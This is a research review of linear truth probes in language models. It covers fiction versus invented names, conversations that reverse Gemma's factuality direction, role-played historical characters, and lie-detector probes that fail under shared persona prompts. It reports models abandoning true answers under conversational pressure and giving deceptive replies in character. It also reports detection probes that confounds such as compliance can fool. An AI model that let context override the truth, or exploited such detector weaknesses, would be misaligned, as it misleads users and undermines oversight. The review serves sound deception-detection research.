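"Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story, but no real boy can fly. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used four categories to study whether models represent what could happen. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling a drink with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any possible world.

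The difference between the last two categories matters for fiction. A story can make an impossible event true, because some possible worlds have different laws of nature. On Lewis's account of fiction, no story could make it true that someone chilled a drink with yesterday.

For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). They subtracted one sentence's activation at the final full stop from the other's, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get a vector. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along that vector.

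They then tested the vectors on three other datasets, where events were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons. For instance, being born with two wings breaks the laws of biology, and baking in a freezer breaks those of physics. They compared the vectors with a simpler method that chooses the sentence the model gives the higher probability. In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors did at least as well as this method for every pair of categories they tested. In smaller models the results were mixed.

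The vectors reliably classified pairs of sentences on which sentence probability was systematically wrong. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable, while "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is only improbable, even though "microscope" often appears near "scientific research". This shows that a linear direction can capture a distinction that word association gets wrong, though it doesn't show that Ying and colleagues' probes are free of word association.

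As models grew larger, as training went on, and from earlier layers to later ones, the vectors first separated inconceivable events from the rest, and only last separated improbable events from impossible ones. Young children also find it difficult to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones.

Lepori and colleagues used the vectors to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted a logistic regression to each sentence's scores along three of the vectors and made predictions only for sentences left out of the fitting. The table shows some of the predictions for Gemma-2-9B, along with those of a regression that used only the sentence's probability.

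| Someone is about to... | Share of people who said "possible" | Prediction from vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The regression on sentence probability gives almost the same prediction for everything. The vectors follow people's judgements closely, even for staying awake for five days, which people disagreed about. Across three datasets of human judgements, the vectors predicted both the answers and the amount of disagreement better than the alternatives.

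The evidence that models use these vectors is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues added the vector for improbable events to a small Gemma model, its completions of "Someone fixed the car with a" included "rubber band". With the vector for inconceivable events, they included "smile". The completions became less probable in the expected order, but the comparison was with an unmodified model, with no control that added random vectors of the same length. Some of the drop in probability could therefore come from disturbing the model at all.

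Whether an event is possible is also a separate question from whether a statement about it is true, since most possible events never happen. A model could therefore place "Peter Pan can fly" on the true side of a truth direction and on the impossible side of one of these vectors, but neither study scored the same sentences in both ways. A model that placed the sentence this way could represent the real world's laws while treating a story's exceptions to them as true.

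### Relabelling fiction and invented names as true

Ying and colleagues labelled fictional statements by what holds in the fiction. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead labelled all their fictional statements "neither", meaning neither true nor false in the real world. They used statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. One fictional statement is that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

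They also made statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A program generated the names by imitating the letter patterns of real or fictional ones, and the researchers searched databases and the web to check that the names weren't already in use. A model can store the fact that Bikini Bottom comes from a cartoon, but it has no stored information about Norminsk.

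A linear probe divides the activation space into two regions, true and not true. Dies and colleagues first trained a probe with only real facts labelled true, then retrained it with one group of other statements, such as the fictional ones, also labelled true. If the boundary moved, the second probe could misclassify real facts that the first had classified as true. The table shows how often this happened across 21 models, as a share of all judgements on real facts held out from training.

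| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fictional statements | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Only those true in the fiction | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Invented, with letter patterns from real words | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fiction | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Random activations | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally disturb the probe at least as much as familiar fiction, but the differences are small and the pattern reverses for cities. Relabelling random activations, which have no meaning, did about as much damage as relabelling the invented medicines. For cities, relabelling inventions of the first kind mostly enlarged the true region, bringing in 3.5% of the judgements and pushing out 0.7%. The probe's classification of real facts thus seems fairly stable whatever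 else one labels true.

Dies and colleagues also tried mass-mean probing, which uses only the class averages. This probe was much less stable, and it lost between 32% and 73% of its judgements when random activations were relabelled. They regard its results as mostly an artefact of the method. Still, it lost more judgements with all fictional statements relabelled as true (4.8% for cities, 4.3% for medicines and 11.0% for words) than with only those that are true in their fiction relabelled (1.2%, 0.1% and 2.5%).

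This would be expected if Ying and colleagues are right that fictional truths already lie on the same side as facts. If so, labelling them true hardly changes the average of the true class, whereas labelling fictional falsehoods true moves it toward the false class. One group is also smaller, which must account for part of the difference.

### Why familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions differ

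The difference between fiction and invention is much larger in the models' answers. Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt, followed by a real fact, and asked whether the fact was true, false or neither. They counted the facts that each model accepted without the 100 statements but rejected with them. The table gives the median over the 21 models.

| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
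|---|---|---|
| All fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Only those true in the fiction | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with letter patterns from real words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fiction | 53% | 67% |

Dies and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity. A model that learned about Bikini Bottom in training has stored it as part of a cartoon, so reading about it gives little reason to revise anything about real cities. Norminsk belongs to no story the model learned in training, so based on the model's stored knowledge, it could be a small town that rarely appears in print. Statements about it can therefore affect how the model treats other obscure places. This explanation fits the facts that models rejected, which in 15 of the 21 models included rare or obscure terms such as "nard" and "ptomaine".

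To check that fiction really was more familiar, they measured the probability each model gave to the words at the end of a statement, such as a city's location. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average for cities was 0.248 in true statements, 0.182 in fictional ones and 0.021 in invented ones. For word definitions, fictional statements again scored about eight times as high as invented ones, but for medicines the ratio was only about two. Some of the fictional medicines and diseases come from obscure sources, including a humorous guide to discredited diseases. The gap in the models' answers was clearer for cities and words than for medicines, where the fiction was unfamiliar, which gives some support to familiarity as the explanation.

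However, the fictional and invented statements differ in more than familiarity. Many fictional cities are in real places, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, which raises the probability of the final words even for a model with no training data about Quahog. The invented statements contain no real place names. A prompt with 100 of them is almost entirely nonsense, which could reasonably lead a model to treat "neither" as the expected answer to whatever comes next. Dies and colleagues counted "neither" as a rejection, so the high rejection rates may partly reflect how the model interpreted the task rather than a loss of confidence in the facts.

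*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* studies probes trained to detect lying on pairs of facts and lies. Such a probe can raise false alarms on fiction, which contains many untrue sentences but isn't meant to deceive. Adding fiction to the training data, labelled as honest, largely solved this for a logistic regression probe but not for mass-mean probing. The activations therefore seem to contain enough information to distinguish fiction from lies, but a probe trained only on facts and lies may not learn to use it. The improvement on fiction did not carry over to reasoning questions.

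## A conversation that reverses the factuality direction, and a story that does not

In the experiments on fiction, the probes scored sentences one at a time, and a sentence about Peter Pan makes its fictional context clear. In ordinary use, a model's prompt may contain pages of dialogue, including false claims in its own earlier replies. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a truth direction in that situation, mainly in the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. After some conversations, the direction gave false answers higher scores than true ones. This effect is much larger than the one Schouten and colleagues found, where a single premise shifted a claim's score part of the way.

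### Scoring both answers to a question

The experiments use sets of yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" is right half the time. One set covers general facts and another covers the model's identity. Two more cover consciousness and chakras, the topics of the main conversations. Some Indian traditions describe chakras as centres of energy in the body.

To score a question, Lampinen and colleagues add it to the end of the prompt as a user's message, then add each answer in turn as the model's reply. A linear probe then gives the activation at the answer word a score z. They find the probe's direction, the factuality direction, by logistic regression on general questions. The margin for a question is

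margin = z(true answer) − z(false answer).

They average this over a set of questions. The margin is positive if the direction ranks the answers correctly and negative if it ranks them in reverse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked whether a blocked chakra can cause illness. With an empty prompt, "No" scores 2.5 and "Yes" scores −1.5, so the margin of "No" over "Yes" is 4. After a long conversation, "No" scores −3 and "Yes" scores −1, so the margin is −2. A probe that treated every negative score as "false" would label both answers false and miss the reversal. The margin shows the reversal because any shift common to both scores cancels out. Something like this happened in the conversation about consciousness, where all the answers moved somewhat towards the false side and the order of the two also reversed.

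The balance between "yes" and "no" answers also matters, because a direction that represented only the word "yes" would have a positive margin on half the questions and a negative one on the other half, so its average margin would be about zero.

### Opposite day

The first condition is a short scripted game in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model plays along by denying that it is opposite day, then asserts that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

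Gemma continued the game. Its accuracy on general questions, measured against the real facts, fell from 99.0% with an empty prompt to 11.8%, so it gave the opposite answer to most of them. The factuality direction also reversed within a few exchanges.

This reversal is hard to interpret as contextual truth, because opposite day only changes which answers to give. The Earth is still smaller than the sun in the game. The direction apparently tracked which answer the conversation called for. With an empty prompt, that is usually the true answer, so the questions used to fit the direction could not distinguish truth from what the conversation called for.

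Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction on general questions asked after both the empty prompt and the opposite-day prompt. To do well on both, the direction has to score the true answer higher even when the game calls for the false one. They used this more robust direction for the main experiments, although the original gave fairly similar results there.

### Replayed conversations about consciousness and chakras

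In the main experiments, Gemma read conversations that it had not written. Some scripts came from earlier publications, and Google's Gemini wrote others. The researchers changed the names so that the scripts addressed the model as "Gemma". In one conversation, the scripted model reinforces misleading ideas about chakras. The table shows how often Gemma then gave the true answer to each set of questions.

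| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma must still have distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones to score 0% on balanced questions, since a model that could no longer tell them apart would be right about half the time.

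The margins followed the same pattern, becoming negative for questions about the conversation's topic and generally staying positive for general facts. A probe checked only on general facts would therefore have seemed to work at the end of the chakras conversation. The results held across the layers where the direction reliably classified general facts, from about layer 24 onwards.

Accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell by almost 27 percentage points, even though these questions have no obvious connection with chakras. A conversation in which a chatbot endorses mystical claims may change Gemma's answers about itself as well as about chakras.

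Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could be conscious, so the labels for the consciousness questions are open to dispute. Gemma's agreement with these labels fell from 86.4% with an empty prompt to 36.4%, which is at least a large change from its initial answers even if some of the labels are wrong.

### Arguing both sides, and taking it back

Three variations tested how much the reversal depends on who is speaking. In one, Gemma generated its side of the conversation itself ("on-policy" text) instead of reading a script, and the reversal was similar.

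In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued opposite sides of whether they were conscious. The scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. The whole argument stays in the prompt, so the main change from one turn to the next is the side the model has to take.

The last variation added an exchange at the end of the chakras conversation. The user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its answers. In the scripted reply, the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin on chakras back towards the true answers but did not make it reliably positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts also shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

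### Stories that are clearly stories

To see whether the content alone could cause a reversal, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the conversation with a request for a story, followed by the story as the model's reply. They generated two stories with Gemini and edited them by hand. One is about a civilization living inside the sun, and the other is about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model given the story.

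The sun story hardly changed the margins. The story about the conscious model changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. This second story is the better comparison, because it covers the same subject as the consciousness conversation and names the model. So a claim that a chatbot made as itself had a greater effect than a similar claim inside a story.

Two stories are a small sample, and they differ from the conversations in more than framing. Each story is one long reply, whereas the speaker in a conversation commits to a position repeatedly by answering direct questions. The model may also be responding to the user's stance, since a user can encourage a claim in a conversation but only asks for entertainment when requesting a story.

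The questions after the stories are also ordinary questions to an assistant, and the natural reply is about the real world. This would explain how the result fits with the probes of Ying and colleagues, which classified "Peter Pan can fly" as true. That sentence itself evokes the fiction. A question such as "Does anyone live inside the sun?" does not, even after the sun story, so a model that keeps the story separate should score "No" higher. Testing whether it scores "Yes" higher for "In the story, does anyone live inside the sun?" would show whether the direction carries contextual truth for a labelled story.

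### Smaller models, another kind of probe, and steering

The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size matters or whether the smallest model is just worse at using a long prompt. They also tested Qwen3-14B, whose direction reversed on opposite day. But the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, so they had no reliable baseline for measuring change in the longer conversations.

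They repeated the analysis with contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. They ran it 100 times on Gemma and kept the 70 runs whose direction correctly classified at least 90% of held-out general questions. After the conversations, these directions often did worse than guessing on questions about the conversation's topic, as the labelled ones had, and often on general facts too. Directions found without labels therefore seem even less reliable in long conversations than those found with labels.

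The steering experiment used a different direction, fitted to predict from activations just before the answer whether that answer would be "yes". With an empty prompt, pushing Gemma's activations along this direction made "yes" more likely, as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it again made "yes" more likely.

So an intervention that works in a short prompt can do the opposite later in a conversation, and one that works in one long conversation may fail in another. But the steering used a different direction at a different position in the text, so it doesn't show whether the reversed margins affect Gemma's answers.

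### A role or a changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play interpretation, in which the model's activations adapt to whatever part it is playing at the moment, over a fundamental change in what the model knows or "believes". Some of their evidence supports role-play more strongly than the rest.

The alternating argument is the strongest piece of evidence. If one speaker's case had persuaded it, the model's scores should not have swung back as soon as the other speaker's turn came. However, the experiment covers only one subject, on which the model might hold no firm view.

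The similarity between replayed and self-generated conversations is weaker evidence. The researchers consider it consistent with role-play because the scores change whether the model produces the conversation or passively follows it. But a reader persuaded by a dialogue would also change their mind whether or not they had written it. The small effect of the stories also fits changed belief about as well as it fits role-play, because a sensible reader doesn't change their beliefs because of a story that is plainly fiction.

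The added self-criticism is also ambiguous. The scores could have moved back because of a new role or because of the new evidence that the earlier replies were wrong.

The direction may instead track whether an answer is consistent with what the speaker has said so far. Such a direction would alternate with the speakers in an argument and reverse only on the topic under discussion. It would change little after a story, in which the assistant has claimed nothing in its own voice. Fitting the direction on opposite day guards against one way of confusing truth with the expected answer, but may not guard against this one, because the earlier answers in that game were false by an obvious rule.

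*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests why a model might learn something like this. In its account, truth directions can arise because true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements in training text, and false ones alongside other false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. A speaker's next claim depends on what that speaker would accept, which is usually but not always the truth.

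Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar result in short question-and-answer dialogues. He trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then left the probe unchanged as the user replied. If it measured truth, its score should have risen only when the model switched to the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps. The finding held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold for four other models. It is also only a correlation, since the study included no interventions.

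Tran also describes a related study by Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026), in which two models held a dialogue and an assertion by one could shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition was true.

A simpler possibility is that probes trained on short texts fail on long ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Ending every conversation with the same phrase improved this transfer considerably. A general failure of this kind probably doesn't explain Gemma's reversals, because the direction still classified general facts at the end of the same conversations. It may explain more of the failures of contrast-consistent search.

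The factuality direction could also shift during a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) trained a separate classifier at each turn of a discussion to detect whether a model agreed. The classifiers' directions were most similar for neighbouring turns and shifted steadily with turn number. If the factuality direction does the same, the true answers about chakras might still be readable along another direction at the end of the conversation, even if a fixed probe has a negative margin.

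Some probes keep their meaning after the first turn. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for four other states, including interest and focus, in eight models. When the prompt instructed a model to be at one extreme or the other of a state, the probes still separated the two extremes in turns 2 to 10, and the separation was statistically significant in 31 of 32 combinations of model and state. A similar test can check whether a probe transfers to the setting where it will be used.

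Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied few conversations because each needs its own set of questions. They measured the margin at an answer already in the text, too late for it to affect that answer. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing. Finally, they have not established which parts of the network cause the reversal.

Their reading is also in tension with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), in which playing a role changed what models said more than what their activations represented as true.

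### Which conversations move a model away from its usual part

If the reversals come from role-play, they should be most common in conversations that draw a model away from its usual role as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this drift along the main direction in which a model's activations differ between roles. In three models with 27 to 70 billion weights, activations drifted away from the assistant role most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. The conversations about consciousness and chakras resemble the kinds in which activations drifted.

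*ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in long coding sessions, but it rated models' answers rather than measuring their activations. Among the six models that drifted, the change was largest for questions about the model's relationships and about itself as a coder (0.63 and 0.61 on the study's scale), and only 0.09 for plain questions such as "What is your name?". Coding may therefore affect how a model talks about itself without moving its activations far along the direction that separates roles.

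### Stated views over long contexts

Researchers have more evidence about what models say after long contexts than about their activations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled the prompt, then asked again. In the debates and the persuasion task, pairs of models spent up to ten rounds discussing moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. In the reading and research tasks, models read or searched for political material, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

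| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed most after reading, at 27.2%. The models usually moved towards the politics of what they had read. Conservative texts had a larger effect, probably because the models' first answers leaned progressive and left more room to move towards conservative views.

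Geng and colleagues also gave a model tools that implied different positions and recorded which it chose. These tool choices changed too, in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 after a debate, although not always by the same amount as the stated positions. In the persuasion task, stated positions changed in the first few rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

In one experiment on why reading has this effect, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in a text that were most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4's answers changed 90.0% of the time after it read the conservative texts used in this test, whether the texts were complete or missing the 200 most relevant sentences. The model therefore didn't need a text's arguments about a subject to change its position on it. The researchers attribute the change to the broader framing of the material. This looks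 more like adopting a text's general outlook than being convinced by its facts, which fits the role-play interpretation, but the test covered only six texts and ten questions.

Assigned roles don't fully determine what a model says either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) had models argue for or against a position and fill in the same questionnaire after every turn. Some softened towards neutrality, while Grok kept an extreme stance. A GPT model assigned to oppose the position became more supportive of it. If role-play explains these answers, the models aren't simply playing the role in their instructions.

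Such changes also happen beyond moral and political questions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), every model gave up or at least suspended judgement on factual, mathematical or logical claims it had firmly defended, typically within three to eight turns. The researchers adapted each challenge to the model's previous reply and looked for at least one sequence that worked. The result therefore shows that such sequences exist, but does not measure how often an ordinary conversation would have the same effect.

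Political and moral positions have no agreed right answer, so the changes that Geng and colleagues found are not changes from true to false. They measured only the models' answers and actions, and left internal representations to future work. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that reversals like Gemma's may underlie such changes in stated belief, but neither study tested that connection.

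## Playing a character who holds false beliefs

In the conversations that reversed Gemma's factuality direction, nobody told the model which part to play. Telling a model to play a particular character is a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows in advance which false claims the character would accept. In 1882, for example, Charles Darwin would probably have agreed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If a model playing Darwin says this, its answer fits the character but is false. The model also speaks as the character, whereas the model that read about Noor's milk pitcher only had to keep track of what she believed.

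### Claims that the character's era believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Anthropic's Claude wrote 120 era-believed claims, which the character would probably have accepted, and 120 era-false claims on similar topics, which the character would have rejected. Both kinds of claim are false, so a difference between their scores can't come from whether the claims are actually true.

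The researchers put the models into character in four ways:

- A system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the character's life without a name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model to prefer the character's replies to its own, then trained it on descriptions of itself written in character.

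They scored claims with a truth probe that they had trained on simple facts. Raw probe scores depend on the model and on the format of the prompt, so they put them on a common scale:

c = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here s is a claim's raw score, and m_false and m_true are the average raw scores of ordinary false and true statements. An average false statement has a c of 0, and an average true one has a c of 1. For example, if false statements averaged −4 and true ones averaged 6, a claim with a raw score of 0 would have a c of 0.4. The lift is the change in c when the model takes on the character.

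Persona fine-tuning raised the average score of era-believed claims by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. The models had learned the part, since the fine-tuned Llama answered 98.4% of questions about details such as its name and birthplace as the character. After fine-tuning, era-believed claims averaged 0.43 in Llama and 0.36 in Qwen, below the midpoint of 0.5, while claims that were true then and now averaged 0.86. Llama's average for era-believed claims was therefore already about 0.38 before fine-tuning. Superseded theories often sound plausible, which may be why they scored above ordinary falsehoods from the start.

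### Why protected claims stay below the midpoint

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", the change in the score of era-believed claims minus the change in the score of era-false claims. In Llama it was +0.93 after persona fine-tuning and +0.86 with a system prompt. These figures are in raw probe units, so they can't be compared directly with a lift of 0.05.

The gap can also be positive when scores for the character's beliefs don't rise. The table shows how far the raw scores moved at layer 30 of Llama.

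| Kind of statement | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True today and accepted in the character's era | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Obviously false | −1.99 | −2.11 |

After fine-tuning, every kind of statement fell. Era-believed claims fell least, and only slightly, while era-false claims fell by 1.67, which is 1.60 more at this layer. The claims that Darwin would have accepted are therefore "protected" only in comparison with the others, since they started on the false side of the scale and stayed there.

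Simple facts fell even further than obvious falsehoods, so much of the movement probably comes from the change of prompt and has little to do with truth. The layer is also poor for measuring truth. When Sturgeon and colleagues put ordinary statements in chat format, their probe could not separate true from false at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but separated them well at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92). The gaps of +0.93 and +0.86 were measured at layer 56, so the protection doesn't depend on the weaker layer.

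Some of the protection may not depend on the character. The gap at layer 30 was +0.88 with 32 facts about the right character in the prompt, +0.67 with facts about the other characters, and +0.33 with general facts in the style of Wikipedia. In Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

The researchers also trained a probe that separated era-believed from era-false claims with 95.2% accuracy, so Llama carries information about what the character would endorse. The cosine between this direction and the truth direction was −0.003, which they take as evidence that endorsement and truth are distinct inside the model. But Ying and colleagues' results showed that a cosine near zero is weak evidence of this. The truth probe's scores are better evidence. Without any character, era-believed claims averaged −1.10, era-false claims −0.97, and truths from the same era +0.41.

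### Whether the model stands by the claim

Sturgeon and colleagues then tested how firmly the models held the claims. They wrote an era-believed claim into the model's previous reply and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 14.2% of these claims, compared with 64.9% of the true claims from the character's era and 0.5% of the era-false ones. Llama also withdrew about a third of the true claims, so the low rate for era-believed claims may partly reflect a general tendency to back down when challenged. It often stayed in character when it withdrew a claim.

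A second test used a question whose answer depends on the claim. The fine-tuned Llama reasoned as if the claim were true 34.5% of the time.

Open Character Training had much larger effects on behavior. After this training, Llama defended 62.3% of the claims believed in the character's era and reasoned from 70.1% of them, while Qwen defended 41.6% and reasoned from 53.8%. Llama also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before training.

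It is harder to say how much the model's representation of truth changed. The paper gives lifts of +0.124 for Llama and +0.089 for Qwen, but elsewhere it presents the same numbers as gaps between era-believed and era-false claims, so they aren't directly comparable with the lift of 0.05 from persona fine-tuning. The size of the gap also depends on the probe. At layer 56 of Llama, it was +0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model and +0.04 with the original probe. The character training had rotated the truth direction, leaving it with a cosine of 0.40 to the old one. When the researchers kept the original direction but recomputed the averages for true and false statements, the gap was +0.39. All three gaps are positive, so some shift towards the character's beliefs seems real.

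For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The harmful answers here were bad medical advice. In Llama, this training raised the probe scores of claims that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators by 0.28. When challenged, the model defended 56% of the test's false claims, including claims about ordinary facts, whose probe scores had hardly moved. Defending a claim and representing it as true are therefore separate, and a model can do either one without the other. Within the persona fine-tuned models, a claim's probe score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended it.

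All the probe scores come from statements that Sturgeon and colleagues placed in the user's message, so the probe measured activations while the model was reading. Those activations may differ when the model makes the false claim itself.

### Default belief

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used replies that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B had generated while playing 15 characters. Some characters were present-day, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, and others were historical, such as a medieval physician. Five were fictional, including a Party member from George Orwell's *1984* and a British wizard from Harry Potter. The system prompt assigned the character ("You are an orthodox Party member from Airstrip One") but did not state the character's beliefs about the facts in question. The user then asked, for example, whether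 British law permits only one political party, and the model had to reply in a short sentence that implied yes or no.

They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even if it is exactly what the character would say. The default belief is the answer the model gives consistently as its ordinary assistant self, with no role and no incentive to say otherwise. They checked it by asking each question five times with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and some randomness in the sampling. Their reason for using the same standard for every character is practical, since users see the same false content whatever produced it.

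Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, mention other candidates for whose belief should count: the base model, a single instance of it with a particular prompt, and the model while it plays a particular persona.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise two objections that apply here. A model that plays a deceptive character may just be following instructions in a fictional setting, with no intention to mislead anyone. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere could still be honest. These are good reasons not to call the wizard's replies lies. They matter less for the narrower question of whether the default answer can still be read from the model's activations while it says the opposite, because that question doesn't depend on whether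 the replies count as lies.

The researchers kept 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the character. Each model gave two replies per question, and the first author checked all 8,916 replies by hand.

### Two replies under the same character prompt

In the original data, every true reply follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognizing the prompt. To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues put both replies after the character prompt, a setup they call the shared-persona prefill. For example, the conspiracy theorist's system prompt comes before both a denial of the 1969 Moon landing and the assistant's statement that it happened.

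They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, which differ mainly in their training data. One of the eight, from *Did you lie?* (2026), reads the model's activations while the model answers that question about its previous reply. The table gives the AUROC for Llama, averaged over the 15 characters. Scores below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rank false replies above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each reply under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt |
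|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and falsehoods as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same statements as the model's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Nearly the same, with "dishonest" in the instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Short scenes in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
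| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed to work until both replies had the same prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. The character prompt seems to cause this drop. The drop can't be due only to inserting a reply that the model would not have given, because the probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both replies after the assistant prompt instead.

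### Likelihood, the character's belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned something that usually accompanies truth in their training data but not in role-play. They built a test for each of three such confounds, in which the confound always favors the false reply.

| Confound | Example | True reply | False reply | Earlier probes (AUROC) | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
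| How probable the reply is | A quiz has repeatedly given a point for wrong answers, then asks whether 11 is prime | Yes | No | 0.399 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The character's stated belief | Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the reply may agree with her or not | 42 | 13 | 0.000 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance with an instruction | The answer to 7 + 6 must be in square brackets | (13) | [11] | 0.032 to 0.393, and one at 0.956 | 1.000 |

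Likelihood is a confound because a model with ordinary training usually assigns higher probability to true answers than to false ones. In 83.1% of pairs in the original persona data, the assistant's true reply was more probable under the assistant prompt than the character's false reply was under the character prompt. When both replies are scored under the character prompt, the false reply is more probable, since the model generated it under that prompt.

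The second test separates a character's belief from an instruction to express it. Nora's system prompt describes what she thinks but doesn't specify which answer to give, so neither reply disobeys it. A probe that favors 13 tracks Nora's belief rather than the correct arithmetic.

Compliance was the most damaging confound. Eight of the nine versions of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they tended to rank a wrong answer in the right brackets above a right answer in the wrong ones. The exception was the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", whose scores were already reversed on ordinary replies.

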